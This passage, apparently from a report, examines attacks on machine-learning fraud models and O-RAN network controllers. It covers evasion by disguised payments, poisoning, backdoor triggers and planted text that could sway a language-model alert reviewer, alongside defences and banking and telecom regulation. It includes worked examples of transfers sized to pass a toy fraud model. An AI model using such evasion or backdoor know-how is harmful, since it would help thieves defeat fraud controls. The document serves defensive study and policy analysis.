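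Recalculating the features is the hard part. In the toy fraud model, cutting a transfer from €2,000 to €1,200 also cuts the 24-hour total by €800. The effect of changing the transfer's time is harder to calculate, because earlier payments may drop out of the 24-hour window. Exact recalculation would be slow, so Melo and colleagues estimated the effect. For a large shop's monthly sales count, the program looked up the average at the new time. For one card's recent payments, it used a separate model trained on payments with shifted times.

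The program also had a points limit for each disguise. Melo and colleagues used interviews with fraud experts to set the points: 3 for changing the network address, 4 for the location, up to 18 for the time and up to 26 for the amount. A new card number with otherwise similar details counted as 33 points, and a completely different card as 49. A limit of 30 therefore ruled out a new card, while 65 allowed one. They describe these values as illustrative.

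The study used 34 million online card payments, with ten weeks of data for training, four for tuning and six for testing. Frauds made up 1.2% of these payments, a higher share than in reality, because the sample included every card with a fraud but only 5% of the others.

The study measured performance with partial AUC, which scores how well a model ranks frauds above legitimate payments, using only thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1% of legitimate payments. Without an attack, the undefended model scored 0.42 out of 1. Moderately strong attacks cut its score by about 30%, and the most aggressive ones made it no better than random guessing. Adversarial training prevented these large drops.

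The defence lowered the score on ordinary payments by 4% to 7%, at worst from 0.42 to about 0.39. The drop was largest for models trained against the strongest attacks. One version had lost only about 1% in the tuning weeks, so a bank that relied on tuning results could underestimate the drop.

Whether the defence is worthwhile depends on how many frauds are disguised. Suppose the defended model always scores 7% below the undefended model's normal level, while the undefended model's score falls by 30% on disguised frauds. If we treat the score as a simple average over frauds, the defended model does better overall when more than about 23% of frauds are disguised. If the defence lowers the score by only 4%, that threshold falls to about 13%. Public crime figures don't show whether disguised frauds are anywhere near that common.

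The test was fairly demanding because the program also attacked the defended models and had access to their scores, which a thief at a checkout doesn't. But training and testing used the same kind of search. A model trained with a budget of 30 resisted small disguises better than models trained with larger budgets, so a bank has to guess how much effort thieves will make. Melo and colleagues suggest a harder test, using data from a period when criminals had definitely changed their methods.

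### Changing the model before thieves learn it

A bank can also make a thief's knowledge go out of date. Suppose it sometimes replaces the toy model with a second one:

z = −4 + 1.5 × (24-hour total, in thousands of euros) + 2.5 if the payee is new + 1 if it is night

A thief has learned that a €1,200 daytime transfer to a new payee passes the first model with a score of −0.1. The second model scores it 0.3 and blocks it. But a thief who knows about both models can send €900, which passes both with scores of −0.7 and −0.15. Against this thief, switching models reduces the amount stolen per payment by €300 but doesn't stop the fraud.

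Security researchers call this approach moving-target defence. In 2018, Mead, Lewris and colleagues simulated a simple version in *Detecting Fraud in Adversarial Environments*. A reinforcement-learning program played a thief who paid $50 for each stolen card. It could make up to five purchases per card, stopping if the bank refused a payment, and earned $5 for each small purchase and $50 for each large one. The program used 200 cards to find the most profitable sequence of purchases.

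With a fixed decision threshold, the thief soon learned the best sequence. The researchers then changed the threshold at random after a set number of cards. As they shortened the interval from 64 cards to 16, the thief captured a smaller share of the money available. Shorter intervals brought little further benefit.

A thief who captures a smaller share of the possible takings can still steal more, since 60% of $200 is $120 and 90% of $100 is $90. The simulation didn't count the honest customers whom the bank would block at each threshold. The fraud model was also weak, with three features and an AUC of 0.64, where random guessing gives 0.5.

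The thief was also slow to adapt, because its learning method averaged the results from every card with equal weight. A person who noticed that the bank had changed its limit would probably ignore the older results. A real bank would also struggle to copy the 16-card schedule, because it can't tell how many cards one thief has tried.

*RESONANT* (Abdel Messih, Cody and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea further by switching between whole fraud models. Its defence uses reinforcement learning to choose when to switch, while a simulated attacker and the bank take turns. It performed up to twice as well as the alternatives, which included a fixed model and random switching.

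The drawback of switching models is that the bank sometimes uses one that isn't its best. Peter Beling, who worked on both earlier studies, examined this drawback in *Moving Target Defense in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, a 2025 abstract listed by the University of Edinburgh Business School. It draws on an old finding from credit scoring that several well-tuned models often perform almost equally well. In simulations with 80 million real transactions, switching often lowered AUC by less than 2%. Under harsher attacks the benefits outweighed this loss, especially when the attacker learned over a long period.

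That 2% fall in AUC isn't directly comparable with the 4% to 7% drop from adversarial training. Full AUC includes thresholds that would flag far too many honest customers, so a small fall in it could hide a larger drop in performance at the thresholds banks use. Testing and maintaining several models would also add work.

Switching models helps only if they differ in ways that affect the attack. In the two-month Milan simulation, retraining every week instead of every two weeks usually didn't substantially change the amount stolen. The retrained models may have been too similar to make the attacker's surrogate outdated.

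### Protecting a network controller

Moving-target defence has produced larger gains in a simulated network. *Towards Secure Intelligent O-RAN Architecture* (2024) tested a learned controller that decides which service requests a network accepts. An attack cut the acceptance rate by 91% when there was a single controller, but by only 21.5% when several versions of the controller were available.

Much of this improvement may come from the assumption that the attacker corrupts one version at random during training. If a network chose at random among four versions and only one was corrupt, the average damage would be about a quarter of 91%, or 23%, which is close to the reported result. An attacker who could corrupt the training data for all the versions might do much more damage.

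Another defence is to look for suspicious data or behaviour inside the RIC. In *Performance Analysis of an AI-Based IDS xApp for Cyberattack Anomaly Detection*, Yu and Kim (2026) designed an intrusion detector to run as an xApp within the near-real-time RIC's one-second limit. Speed matters because a warning can't prevent an action that another xApp has already taken.

A detector may need several measurements to recognise an attack. The KPM detector that Alimohammadi and colleagues tested examines ten consecutive records, and equipment typically sends one a second. When an attack begins, nine of those ten records are still genuine. It could take about ten seconds for all ten to be false, while a traffic-steering xApp can move a phone in less than a second.

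Robust training prepares the controller to make acceptable decisions with false data. *Unmasking Vulnerabilities*, by Ergu, Nguyen and colleagues, showed why this might be useful for resource allocation. In its attacks, compromised phones or jammers falsify reports of signal power, cutting data rates by up to 40%. Ergu later worked on RADAR, a learned resource allocator meant to resist such attacks. *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing* cites RADAR as related work.

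Lu and colleagues describe two general ways to make a learned controller more robust. Developers can train it under more varied conditions, or they can optimise it directly against uncertainty. Some researchers train it against a second program that learns to disrupt it. The aim of this kind of training is often to find the policy π that achieves

max over π of [ min over δ of R(π, δ) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

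R is the reward, δ is the attacker's change and ε is the largest change allowed. The controller searches for the policy that performs best under the worst permitted attack.

Training a model for the worst case can reduce average performance when attacks are rare. In an invented example, a cell can give all its capacity to phone A or phone B. Phone A would get 10 megabits per second, a figure the operator can verify. Phone B reports that it would get 20, but if the report is false it would get 4. A model trained for the worst case chooses A, which halves the speed whenever B's report is true. Averaged over many decisions, choosing A gives a higher speed only if B's report is false more than 62.5% of the time.

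### How much electricity a defence uses

*The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures the energy use of deep partition aggregation, a defence against poisoning. This method divides the training data into separate groups and trains one model on each. The models then vote on every answer.

Voting helps because each record the attacker adds affects only one model. If 11 of 15 models vote for one answer and four for another, the attacker has to change at least four votes to reverse the result, so three added records can't be enough, whatever they contain.

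Losada and colleagues tested the defence far beyond the range where this guarantee helps, altering between 5% and 40% of a training set of 50,000 images. Altering 20% meant changing 10,000 images, enough to put hundreds in each of the 15 groups. The defence still worked fairly well. Accuracy stayed around 80%, and the attacker's intended errors occurred less than 1% of the time with up to 15% of the data poisoned, but 28% of the time with 40% poisoned.

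Training 500 models instead of 15 increased energy use by more than 10%, or over 200 watt-hours, about what a 100-watt bulb uses in two hours. The amount of poisoned data had no clear effect on energy use, because the defence processes false and genuine examples in the same way.

The energy comparison was between two versions of the defence, so it doesn't measure how much energy the defence would add to an unprotected network. The version with 500 models was also a poor choice, because its accuracy was only about 50%. The images were from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, and a model that reads KPMs could need much more or much less energy.

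Delay may be a bigger obstacle than electricity use for an xApp. Every model has to produce a prediction before the vote, and Losada and colleagues warn that defences may struggle to meet O-RAN's time limits, though they didn't measure the delay. They also point out that a defence's pattern of energy use could reveal to an attacker which method the network uses.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

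A defence can look strong until someone designs an attack with it in mind. Distillation worked well in the radio tests by Chiejina and colleagues, but it made the later surrogate attack by Gajjar and colleagues only slightly harder.

The table compares how researchers tested several other defences.

| Study | Defence | Attacker in the test | Did the attacker adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melo and colleagues | Adversarial training | Sees fraud scores and changes payment details | Yes, using the same kind of search as in training |
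| Mead and colleagues | Changing thresholds | Learns from approvals and refusals | Yes, but slowly |
| Abdel Messih and colleagues | Switching fraud models | Learns over repeated rounds | Yes, in a simulation |
| *Towards Secure Intelligent O-RAN Architecture* | Several versions of a controller | Corrupts one version at random | No |
| Alimohammadi and colleagues | Checking KPMs before xApps read them | Inflates a phone's measurements | No |
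| Losada and colleagues | Voting among separately trained models | Poisons a share of the training data | No |

The evidence is strongest for adversarial training of fraud models, because the test used real payments and new attacks on the defended model. The payment simulations also let the attacker learn, but their results depend heavily on how the simulated thief behaves. Operators have less reason to rely on the network results in the table, because those attackers didn't change their methods to get around the defence.

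### What banks and operators do

Banks and operators disclose little about how they protect their models from attacks. The banks in the ECB's workshops test each new version of a fraud model before using it. Testing can help against poisoning, but only if staff look for the harmful behaviour that poisoning causes.

Human review offers less protection against evasion because reviewers mainly see payments the model has flagged. A bank could also check a random sample of approved payments, but few of these would be frauds. In the earlier example of a bank with 10 million honest payments, an attack left about 4,000 frauds undetected. Reviewing 0.1% of the approved payments would cost about €60,000 and find about four of those frauds. The sample could still help the bank check the model and correct its training data.

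Fixed rules can limit losses after an attacker has fooled the model. For example, a bank might cap transfers to new payees at €1,000 a day. This would stop the €1,200 transfer that passes the toy model. But it would also stop an honest customer from paying a new builder €1,200, and a thief who knew the rule could still send €900.

An attack exercise can show whether these layers work together. Cartella and colleagues came close to running one when they submitted disguised transactions to a live fraud system. For networks, *Open RAN*, by the security company Trend Micro, describes a test xApp that can carry out six attacks. Operators could try such a test, but this example doesn't show that they routinely do.

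Trend Micro recommends that operators vet xApps before installing them and give each one as few permissions as possible. These measures would make it harder for a malicious xApp to change another application's data, but they wouldn't stop a cell from sending false measurements through its normal connection.

The company also advises operators to make sure the network can carry traffic if parts of the RIC fail. A fixed algorithm could take over, but a deceived xApp may appear to work normally, so nothing would trigger the switch. The fixed algorithm could also make the same mistake if it relied on the same false KPMs.

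Limiting what the controller can do would work even if nobody had detected the attack. In the backdoor experiment by Lacava and colleagues, the mobile-broadband slice fell from about 30 resource blocks to three. A rule guaranteeing it at least 15 blocks would have left it with about half its usual capacity. The drawback is that the operator couldn't give those blocks to another slice in an emergency without overriding the rule.

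Operators can help banks by sharing information that a thief can't easily change. British mobile networks already send banks signals to help them detect scams, and a similar warning about a recent SIM change could help against SIM swaps. In the toy model, an intercepted text-message code let a €2,000 night transfer pass. If the phone company reported that the customer's SIM had changed that day, the bank could ignore the code and block the transfer, but it would also block some customers who had just bought a new phone. A thief could wait for the warning to expire, but the victim's phone would have no service in the meantime, giving the victim time to notice.

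## What do bank supervisors ask of fraud models?

The main American guidance on banks' models does not mention deliberate attacks, and a bank can disregard it without criticism from examiners. Three federal agencies wrote it: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Their examiners can read test reports and loss records that outsiders never see, so their questions can affect how thoroughly a bank checks its fraud model.

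The agencies issued the guidance on April 17, 2026, to replace SR 11-7, from 2011. The Federal Reserve published it in *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, and the OCC announced it to national banks in *Model Risk Management* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-13.

### What counts as a model

The agencies define a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The 2011 definition did not include the word "complex". The new definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet sum, and fixed rules that are not based on such theories. The guidance also excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself, because the agencies consider both too new and fast-changing. It covers other kinds of AI.

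A bank might screen payments with boosted trees, a set of fixed rules, and a language model that reviews the alerts. The boosted trees are clearly a model under this definition because they use statistics to estimate the probability of fraud.

A rule that refuses every payment from a stolen card is clearly not a model. A €1,000 daily cap on transfers to new payees is harder to classify. It is a fixed rule if a manager picked a round number, but if an analyst chose it by estimating fraud losses at different limits, it rests on statistical theory and the guidance arguably applies. The toy fraud model is also borderline. It would fit in a spreadsheet, but a bank that estimated its three weights from past frauds would have built a logistic regression.

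Leaving the rules out of validation matters because a thief has to get past both the model and the rules. If the bank removed the €1,000 cap to please customers, the model's validation results would stay the same, but a thief could then send the €1,200 daytime transfer that the toy model passes.

The language model is generative AI, so the April guidance doesn't cover it. The agencies add that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for any tool outside the guidance. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article in American Banker, argued in June that banks still have to deal with the risks of such systems.

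The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though smaller banks may find it relevant if they use many models or unusually complex ones. Assets are only a rough guide to fraud risk, because mortgages add to a bank's assets without making it more attractive to card thieves, and a card issuer can handle a huge number of payments with a fairly small balance sheet.

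### Validation without an attacker

Validation means checking that a model works as expected and finding its limitations. Under the guidance, banks generally validate a model before they first use it, but if the business need is urgent they can use it before validation, with closer monitoring or limits on its use. SR 11-7 asked banks to review each model at least once a year, but the new text sets no fixed interval.

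One part of validation examines whether the model's design makes sense. Reviewers can't judge this by reading hundreds of boosted trees, so the agencies accept other evidence, such as measures of which features affect the score most or a comparison with another model. Another part, outcomes analysis, compares the model's outputs with what happened later. For a fraud model, that means checking old scores against chargebacks and customer complaints.

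These checks can miss evasion because they replay frauds that thieves have already committed. Suppose the bank's records include the €2,000 night transfer to a new payee. The toy model blocks it, so the validator counts a success. In an attack test, the validator could change the amount and the hour, and would soon find that €1,200 in the daytime passes. Testing on a later period, which the agencies also suggest, helps only if thieves had already adapted by then, and even then they would have adapted to the bank's old model rather than the new one.

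Monitoring can detect an attack once the model is in use, but it relies on victims reporting fraud. In an invented example, a bank's model catches 800 of 1,000 frauds, or 80%. Thieves then add 200 disguised payments that all get through, and the true detection rate falls to 67%.

| Victims of the disguised payments who complain | Frauds the bank knows about | Detection rate the bank calculates |
|---|---|---|
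| All | 1,200 | 67% |
| Half | 1,100 | 73% |
| None | 1,000 | 80% |

A bank relies on complaints to see that its fraud model is performing worse. Some complaints arrive weeks after the money has gone, and if nobody complains, the model seems to work as well as ever. The guidance tells banks to watch for changes in products, customers, data and market conditions, among other things, but it does not list criminals who study the model.

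A bank can follow the guidance without running attack tests, but it could easily fit them into this process. The guidance recommends "effective challenge", in which independent experts review a model critically and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. It also says banks should understand a model's limitations, which surely include weakness against disguised payments. Melo and colleagues' attack program, which alters known frauds within a budget, would be a reasonable tool for testing that weakness.

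The same principles apply when a bank buys its fraud model, even if the seller keeps the code and training data secret. The bank could still run a black-box attack on a test copy, since that needs only the model's outputs. More guidance on suppliers may follow, as the three agencies and the regulator of credit unions asked for comments on a draft in September 2026 (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*).

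How much work a model gets depends on its materiality, which combines its purpose with the amount of business it affects. A fraud model could therefore be a fairly low priority at a large bank, since it might prevent several million dollars of losses a year while a credit model is used to decide on billions of dollars of loans. But the agencies generally see models that manage financial risk as riskier than others, and fraud models are arguably among them.

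### "Super Intelligence" for examiners

On November 4, 2026, the OCC published Bulletin 2026-54, a separate federal text for the language model that reviews alerts. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) uses its title term for everything that American law previously called artificial intelligence, together with the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", and not just for machines far cleverer than people. Even a boosted-tree fraud model therefore counts as super intelligence. The name follows an executive order from earlier that autumn.

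The framework lists fraud detection among the uses that examiners may review. But for models that are neither generative nor agentic, such as boosted trees, a footnote refers examiners back to the April guidance, so the new text adds little for those models.

The OCC wrote its AI framework for examiners, and banks aren't expected to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The framework sets no enforceable standards, but banks may follow it anyway. They typically comply closely with such guidance, according to Schroeder's Reuters report, *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026).

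Under the OCC's overarching principle, controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure or misuse grow. A system's permissions can therefore matter more than its sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. The April guidance would exclude that simple agent if its rules were not based on statistical or financial theory.

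The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components under six headings. The table applies each heading to the alert reviewer, with invented examples of questions an examiner might ask.

| Heading | Possible question about a language model that reviews fraud alerts |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Can it close an alert, or only recommend that a person do so? |
| Risk | If it closes a real fraud, can the bank still recover the money? |
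| Control | Can the text in a payment reference change its verdict? |
| Oversight | Who is responsible for it, and who sees its error rate? |
| Resilience | Could staff switch it off tomorrow and handle the alerts themselves? |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that its controls still work? |

The OCC distinguishes two forms of human control, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). With a human in the loop, a person approves each output before the bank acts on it. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts first, and a person monitors it with the authority and practical ability to step in.

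Human oversight of fraud alerts needs to be practical. If the language model closes 500 alerts an hour, one employee watching the screen has about seven seconds for each. That person can switch the system off but can't meaningfully check its decisions. Human review also has limits because a false payment reference could mislead the person as well as the model.

On cybersecurity, the framework comes much closer to addressing deliberate attack than the April guidance does. Morrison Foerster lists data and model integrity among the controls that a bank may extend to its AI systems. An agent's tools and permissions can count as part of its attack surface, the places where an attacker could get at it. Removing the reviewer's permission to close alerts would shrink that surface. The section on resilience also covers outside agents that deal with the bank through its normal channels. Such an agent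 could be a customer's shopping assistant, but it could also be used by a thief.

The framework has a separate component on testing, and the right amount of testing may depend on how material the use is. An examiner could reasonably ask whether the bank has tried to fool the reviewer with planted text. But the framework doesn't require banks to run this test, because it sets no requirements for them.

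### State examiners and questions behind closed doors

State agencies also supervise most American banks, and in September 2026 their umbrella group published a guide for examiners who inspect AI. According to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), the guide contains questions, documents to request and risk tiers. It is unclear from the article's summary whether any of the questions concern deliberate attacks. As with the OCC's framework, examiners *may* use these tools.

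The state guide could still reach many banks that the April guidance largely doesn't cover. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors' *2025 Annual Report* counts 3,472 of them, with $8.38 trillion in assets, a third of the industry's total. That averages $2.4 billion per bank, far below the $30 billion threshold. The typical state-supervised bank is probably smaller still, because a few very large banks raise the average. It's also less likely to have its own specialists in attacks on machine learning.

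The Federal Reserve and two other top American regulators were privately questioning banks about their use of advanced models, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, an October Reuters report by Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026). The questions covered Chinese-developed technology, AI agents in cyber defence, and whether banks can control increasingly autonomous systems.

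The regulators' main worries in the Reuters report seem to be cyberattacks and rogue agents that could disrupt many banks at once. None of the questions it describes is about fooling a fraud model. The report relies on unnamed people, and examiners may well be asking about other things. Still, it shows that supervisors can press banks on a subject without first publishing a rule.

### How much power should examiners have?

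The agencies argue that guidance should be flexible because a practice that works for one bank may be inappropriate for another with different risks, or for the same kind of model used for another purpose. In its April announcement, the OCC (2026) presented the change as part of a wider effort to reduce unnecessary burden and concentrate on risk. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said AI's rapid development reinforces the need for guidance that regulators can adapt, the ABA Banking Journal reported in May 2026.

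Fraud models provide some support for this view. A rule written in 2016 might have required banks to use distillation, which had just done well in tests on images, but Carlini and Wagner published attacks that broke it in 2017. A rule requiring adversarial training wouldn't suit every bank either, since that defence is worthwhile only where enough frauds are disguised.

Critics accept much of this but object to the gap it leaves. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, supports no longer applying the 2011 framework to language models but sees a risk in putting nothing in its place. It also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule even though the agencies called it guidance. Banks may therefore doubt that the new guidance is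 as optional as stated. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general wanted Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies on agentic AI. The OCC's framework partly filled the gap six weeks later, but only for the OCC's own examiners.

There is sharper disagreement about what examiners can do when they find a problem. They won't criticize a bank just for ignoring the April guidance, but under a footnote, they may still act against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. When they can act depends on what counts as unsafe or unsound, and the OCC and FDIC proposed a narrower definition in October 2025.

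In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in February, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's top Democrat, and four colleagues asked the two agencies to withdraw the proposal. They argued that it would require examiners to ignore unlikely catastrophes and wait until harm was evident, according to American Banker's *Warren targets narrowed bank risk oversight proposal*.

The OCC and FDIC went ahead with new standards for warnings and enforcement. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that these direct examiners towards material financial risks and away from concerns about process and documentation. The OCC argues that this makes enforcement proportionate and predictable, according to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*. The OCC can still take action against a large bank over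 practices it would tolerate at a small one.

In October 2026, Warren urged regulators to scrap these policies because they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Harker (2026) took a middle position in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, arguing that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. That is less reassuring if examiners have to meet a stricter standard before using those tools.

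Suppose an examiner finds that a bank with $40 billion in assets has never tested its fraud model against disguised payments. No attack has happened, so the examiner can cite only the missing test, which looks like a process concern. Even a successful attack that cost the bank an extra $2 million a year might not count as material, because that would be 0.005% of its assets.

Warren's argument about waiting too long is stronger for a cyberattack that could close a bank than for a fraud model that slowly loses money. Banks also have reason to find weaknesses themselves when they bear the losses. Early intervention by examiners is easier to justify when customers bear the losses, because those losses may never appear in the bank's accounts.

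### Europe, Britain and Singapore

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms to test their computer systems. Firms that supervisors select must also undergo threat-led penetration tests, normally at least every three years. In these tests, specialists use real attackers' methods on live systems that support important functions.

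Such a test could easily cover a payment system, but the testers might overlook the fraud model. Penetration testers usually try to break in, while a thief who sends €1,200 in the daytime uses the bank's service normally. The act doesn't specifically require testers to try disguised payments, but a bank and its supervisor could include them among the scenarios.

European supervisors have recently concentrated on cyber defence and recovery. In July 2026, the ECB told banks, including the European units of four big American ones, to fix gaps in their defences against AI-related cyber risks by October 31, according to Pape's *ECB tells banks* (2026). Anand and colleagues report that the ECB and the Bank of England were also pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. A recovery plan helps a bank restore a fraud model that someone has deleted or corrupted, but it does not help when an attacker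 fools a model that is working normally.

Britain's guidance on models is closer to the American text but treats fixed rules differently. Supervisory statement SS1/23, from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital. It says these banks should consider applying the relevant parts to complex rule-based methods that materially affect decisions, even if those methods aren't models. A British bank could therefore review a complex set of fraud rules when the American guidance wouldn't suggest it. But the statement defines model risk in terms of errors and inappropriate use, so it puts less emphasis on deliberate attacks.

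In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk that apply to all financial institutions and cover generative AI and agents. Under the proposal, a bank would list its boosted trees and its language-model reviewer in the same inventory and assess the risk of each. In the United States, the two systems fall under separate texts, only one of which mentions possible attacks.

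## What rules cover AI in phone networks?

The main telecom security laws in the United States, Britain and the European Union cover attacks on machine learning only through general duties to keep a network secure. The most specific requirements come from the O-RAN Alliance, an industry body that can't impose fines. Its specifications bind a supplier only if an operator writes them into a contract or a regulator adopts them.

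### How an xApp gets permission to run

ETSI, the European telecom standards body, published *O-RAN Security Requirements and Controls Specifications* (2025) as a public edition of the O-RAN Alliance's main security text. Before delivering an xApp, the supplier must test the software package and sign it digitally. If anyone changes the package afterwards, the signature no longer matches. The operator checks the signature, tests the package for known weaknesses and adds its own signature. The computing platform verifies both signatures before it starts the xApp.

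Once running, the xApp registers with the near-real-time RIC, which gives it a unique identity. The operator issues a certificate containing that identity, and the xApp and the RIC use certificates to identify themselves to each other. Encryption protects their messages, and the E2 link to the base stations has similar protection.

The RIC also limits what each xApp may do. It should grant only the permissions the xApp needs, and the operator can restrict an xApp to certain base stations or stop it from sending commands. According to Gajjar and colleagues, these permissions depend on the application's role, or on attributes such as its function. Finally, the RIC checks that data sent over E2 has valid values and isn't arriving too fast.

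| Control | Attack it stops | Attack that can still work |
|---|---|---|
| Signed packages | Someone alters an xApp after the supplier has signed it | The supplier builds in a backdoor before signing |
| Certificates | An unapproved program poses as an approved xApp | The approved xApp is itself malicious |
| Encrypted connections | Someone changes KPMs between a cell and the RIC | The cell sends false KPMs |
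| Limited access to data | An xApp with read-only permission tries to change shared KPMs | An application that needs write permission misuses it |
| Range checks | A cell reports an impossible value | A cell reports a false but plausible value |

A range check should reject the impossible readings in one of the two backdoor triggers that Lacava and colleagues tested, if those readings arrive over E2. It would miss the other trigger, which kept the number of phones and the power headroom within their normal ranges. The check also happens too early to catch a malicious xApp that alters KPMs after they reach the shared database.

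Many of the requirements oblige equipment to "support" a protection, but the operator may still leave it off. The 2025 edition is also inconsistent about the link between rApps and their controller. One clause makes TLS, the standard encryption protocol, optional on that link, while another makes support for it mandatory. When the O-RAN Alliance (2026) polled its operator members in early 2025, their security priorities included mandatory support for the latest version of TLS.

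### A signed application can still misbehave

All these controls depend on the operator approving the right software. Gajjar and colleagues object that the approval process doesn't include continuous checks on what an application does afterwards. An xApp could keep harmful code inactive during testing and switch it on later. They cite a review of Open RAN security in which the NTIA, the US government's telecom policy agency, acknowledged that such code is often undetectable at approval.

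They also compare xApps to the apps in a phone's app store, where harmful software gets through despite automatic scans and reviews. An operator has far fewer programs to check, though. TELUS expected to deploy about 20 rApps in 2026, and a company can examine 20 programs far more closely than a store can examine millions. Close examination helps less when the harmful behaviour is in a model's numerical weights.

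*Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* (2025) argues more broadly that the O-RAN and 3GPP protections mainly secure individual components and lack a trust model that adapts to new threats. Under "zero trust", being inside the network doesn't make a program trusted, and the network keeps rechecking what the program may do.

The O-RAN Alliance has adopted zero trust as a goal. By its own assessment, its specifications reached "Initial" in March 2026, the second of four levels on a scale from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency (*59 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2026*, 2026). But the alliance considers contextual information beyond identity out of scope for its specifications. An operator that wanted to cut off an approved xApp for starting to behave oddly would probably have to design that check itself.

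Software can also fall short of the specifications, so a written requirement does not guarantee a working control. For the master's thesis *Attack Vector Evaluation and Adversary Simulation using xApps*, Dieterich (2025) ran malicious xApps on the O-RAN Software Community's open-source RIC and found gaps between that software and the alliance's security recommendations, particularly in how it isolated xApps from one another and controlled their access. The thesis did not cover attacks on machine learning, and a commercial RIC may be stricter.

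The newer O-RAN requirements include some continuous monitoring. Equipment must raise an alarm when a program uses an abnormal amount of computing resources and count events that could indicate an attack on authentication. These measures could expose a clumsy attacker, but they would probably miss the precomputed attack that Gajjar and colleagues tested, because adding a stored set of numbers to each input takes very little computing.

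Logs are more promising. The 2025 edition requires separate security logs for each xApp, with enough information to find the cause of a system's behaviour. If those logs record every change to the shared database, an engineer could find out which xApp altered a cell's KPMs, but would first have to suspect that the KPMs were wrong.

### Adversarial training becomes a requirement

The edition that ETSI published in June 2025 has no section on machine learning. By February 2026, the alliance had reached version 14.0, and its summary of the mandatory requirements includes a category for AI. That category covers adversarial training, distillation, retraining, using several models together and preventing data poisoning. It also covers hiding a model's energy use and response time, which addresses Losada and colleagues' concern that energy use could reveal a network's defence.

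This is a big change, but the summary lists methods rather than results. Two suppliers could truthfully report using adversarial training even if one had trained its model only on tiny changes and the other on much larger ones. The two studies of the interference xApp suggest that these models could differ greatly in how well they resist an attack. An operator would learn more if suppliers had to report their model's accuracy under a specified attack.

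Independent certification doesn't yet cover xApps. In July 2026 the alliance defined its first security certificate, for the radio unit at the antenna. Its plans for the year also included test schemes for the distributed unit and for the management platform that contains the slower RIC, but not for the near-real-time RIC, which hosts xApps.

### What 3GPP and ETSI have standardised

3GPP, the body behind the 4G and 5G standards, publishes specifications and technical reports, but only the specifications can set requirements. Its main 5G security specification, TS 33.501, has rules on which parts of the core network may fetch a stored machine-learning model. These rules help prevent theft of the model, but they don't help when an attacker feeds it false measurements.

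3GPP has studied data poisoning in the radio network, and a November 2022 draft (3GPP, 2022) listed robustness against it as a key issue. The resulting document, *Study on the security aspects of Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML)* (3GPP, 2022), is a technical report, so operators don't have to comply with it.

The place of AI security in 6G is less certain. In October 2025, Huawei, HiSilicon and Lenovo proposed making it a separate area of 3GPP's security study in *Adding Security area for AI/ML security* (2025). The February 2026 draft of 3GPP's *Study on Security for the 6G System* (2026) had seven areas, none devoted to AI. The draft can still change, and 3GPP has separate studies on AI in the core network.

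One item in the 6G draft could matter for machine learning anyway. It concerns short control messages between phones and base stations, which 5G neither encrypts nor protects against alteration. Phones use them to report how much data they have waiting to send and how much spare transmission power they have. That spare power, called power headroom, formed half of the plausible backdoor trigger. Protecting the messages would make it harder for an outsider to falsify the reports, though an attacker who controls a phone could still send false ones. In February the draft's entries for threats and requirements were still blank.

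ETSI has gone further in two advisory reports, but they cover AI in general rather than phone networks specifically. *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024) covers defences against poisoning and evasion, and *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025) describes both kinds of attack, as well as backdoors.

ETSI published a technical specification, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, in April 2025. Its 13 principles include securing the supply chain, testing a system before release and monitoring its behaviour afterwards. An operator that monitored the behaviour of xApps after release would address the main criticism of O-RAN's approval process.

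ETSI then turned this work into a European Standard under the same title, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026). It addresses threats such as data poisoning, according to TelecomTV's *ETSI issues standard for AI model security*. A European Standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory.

### Telecom regulators

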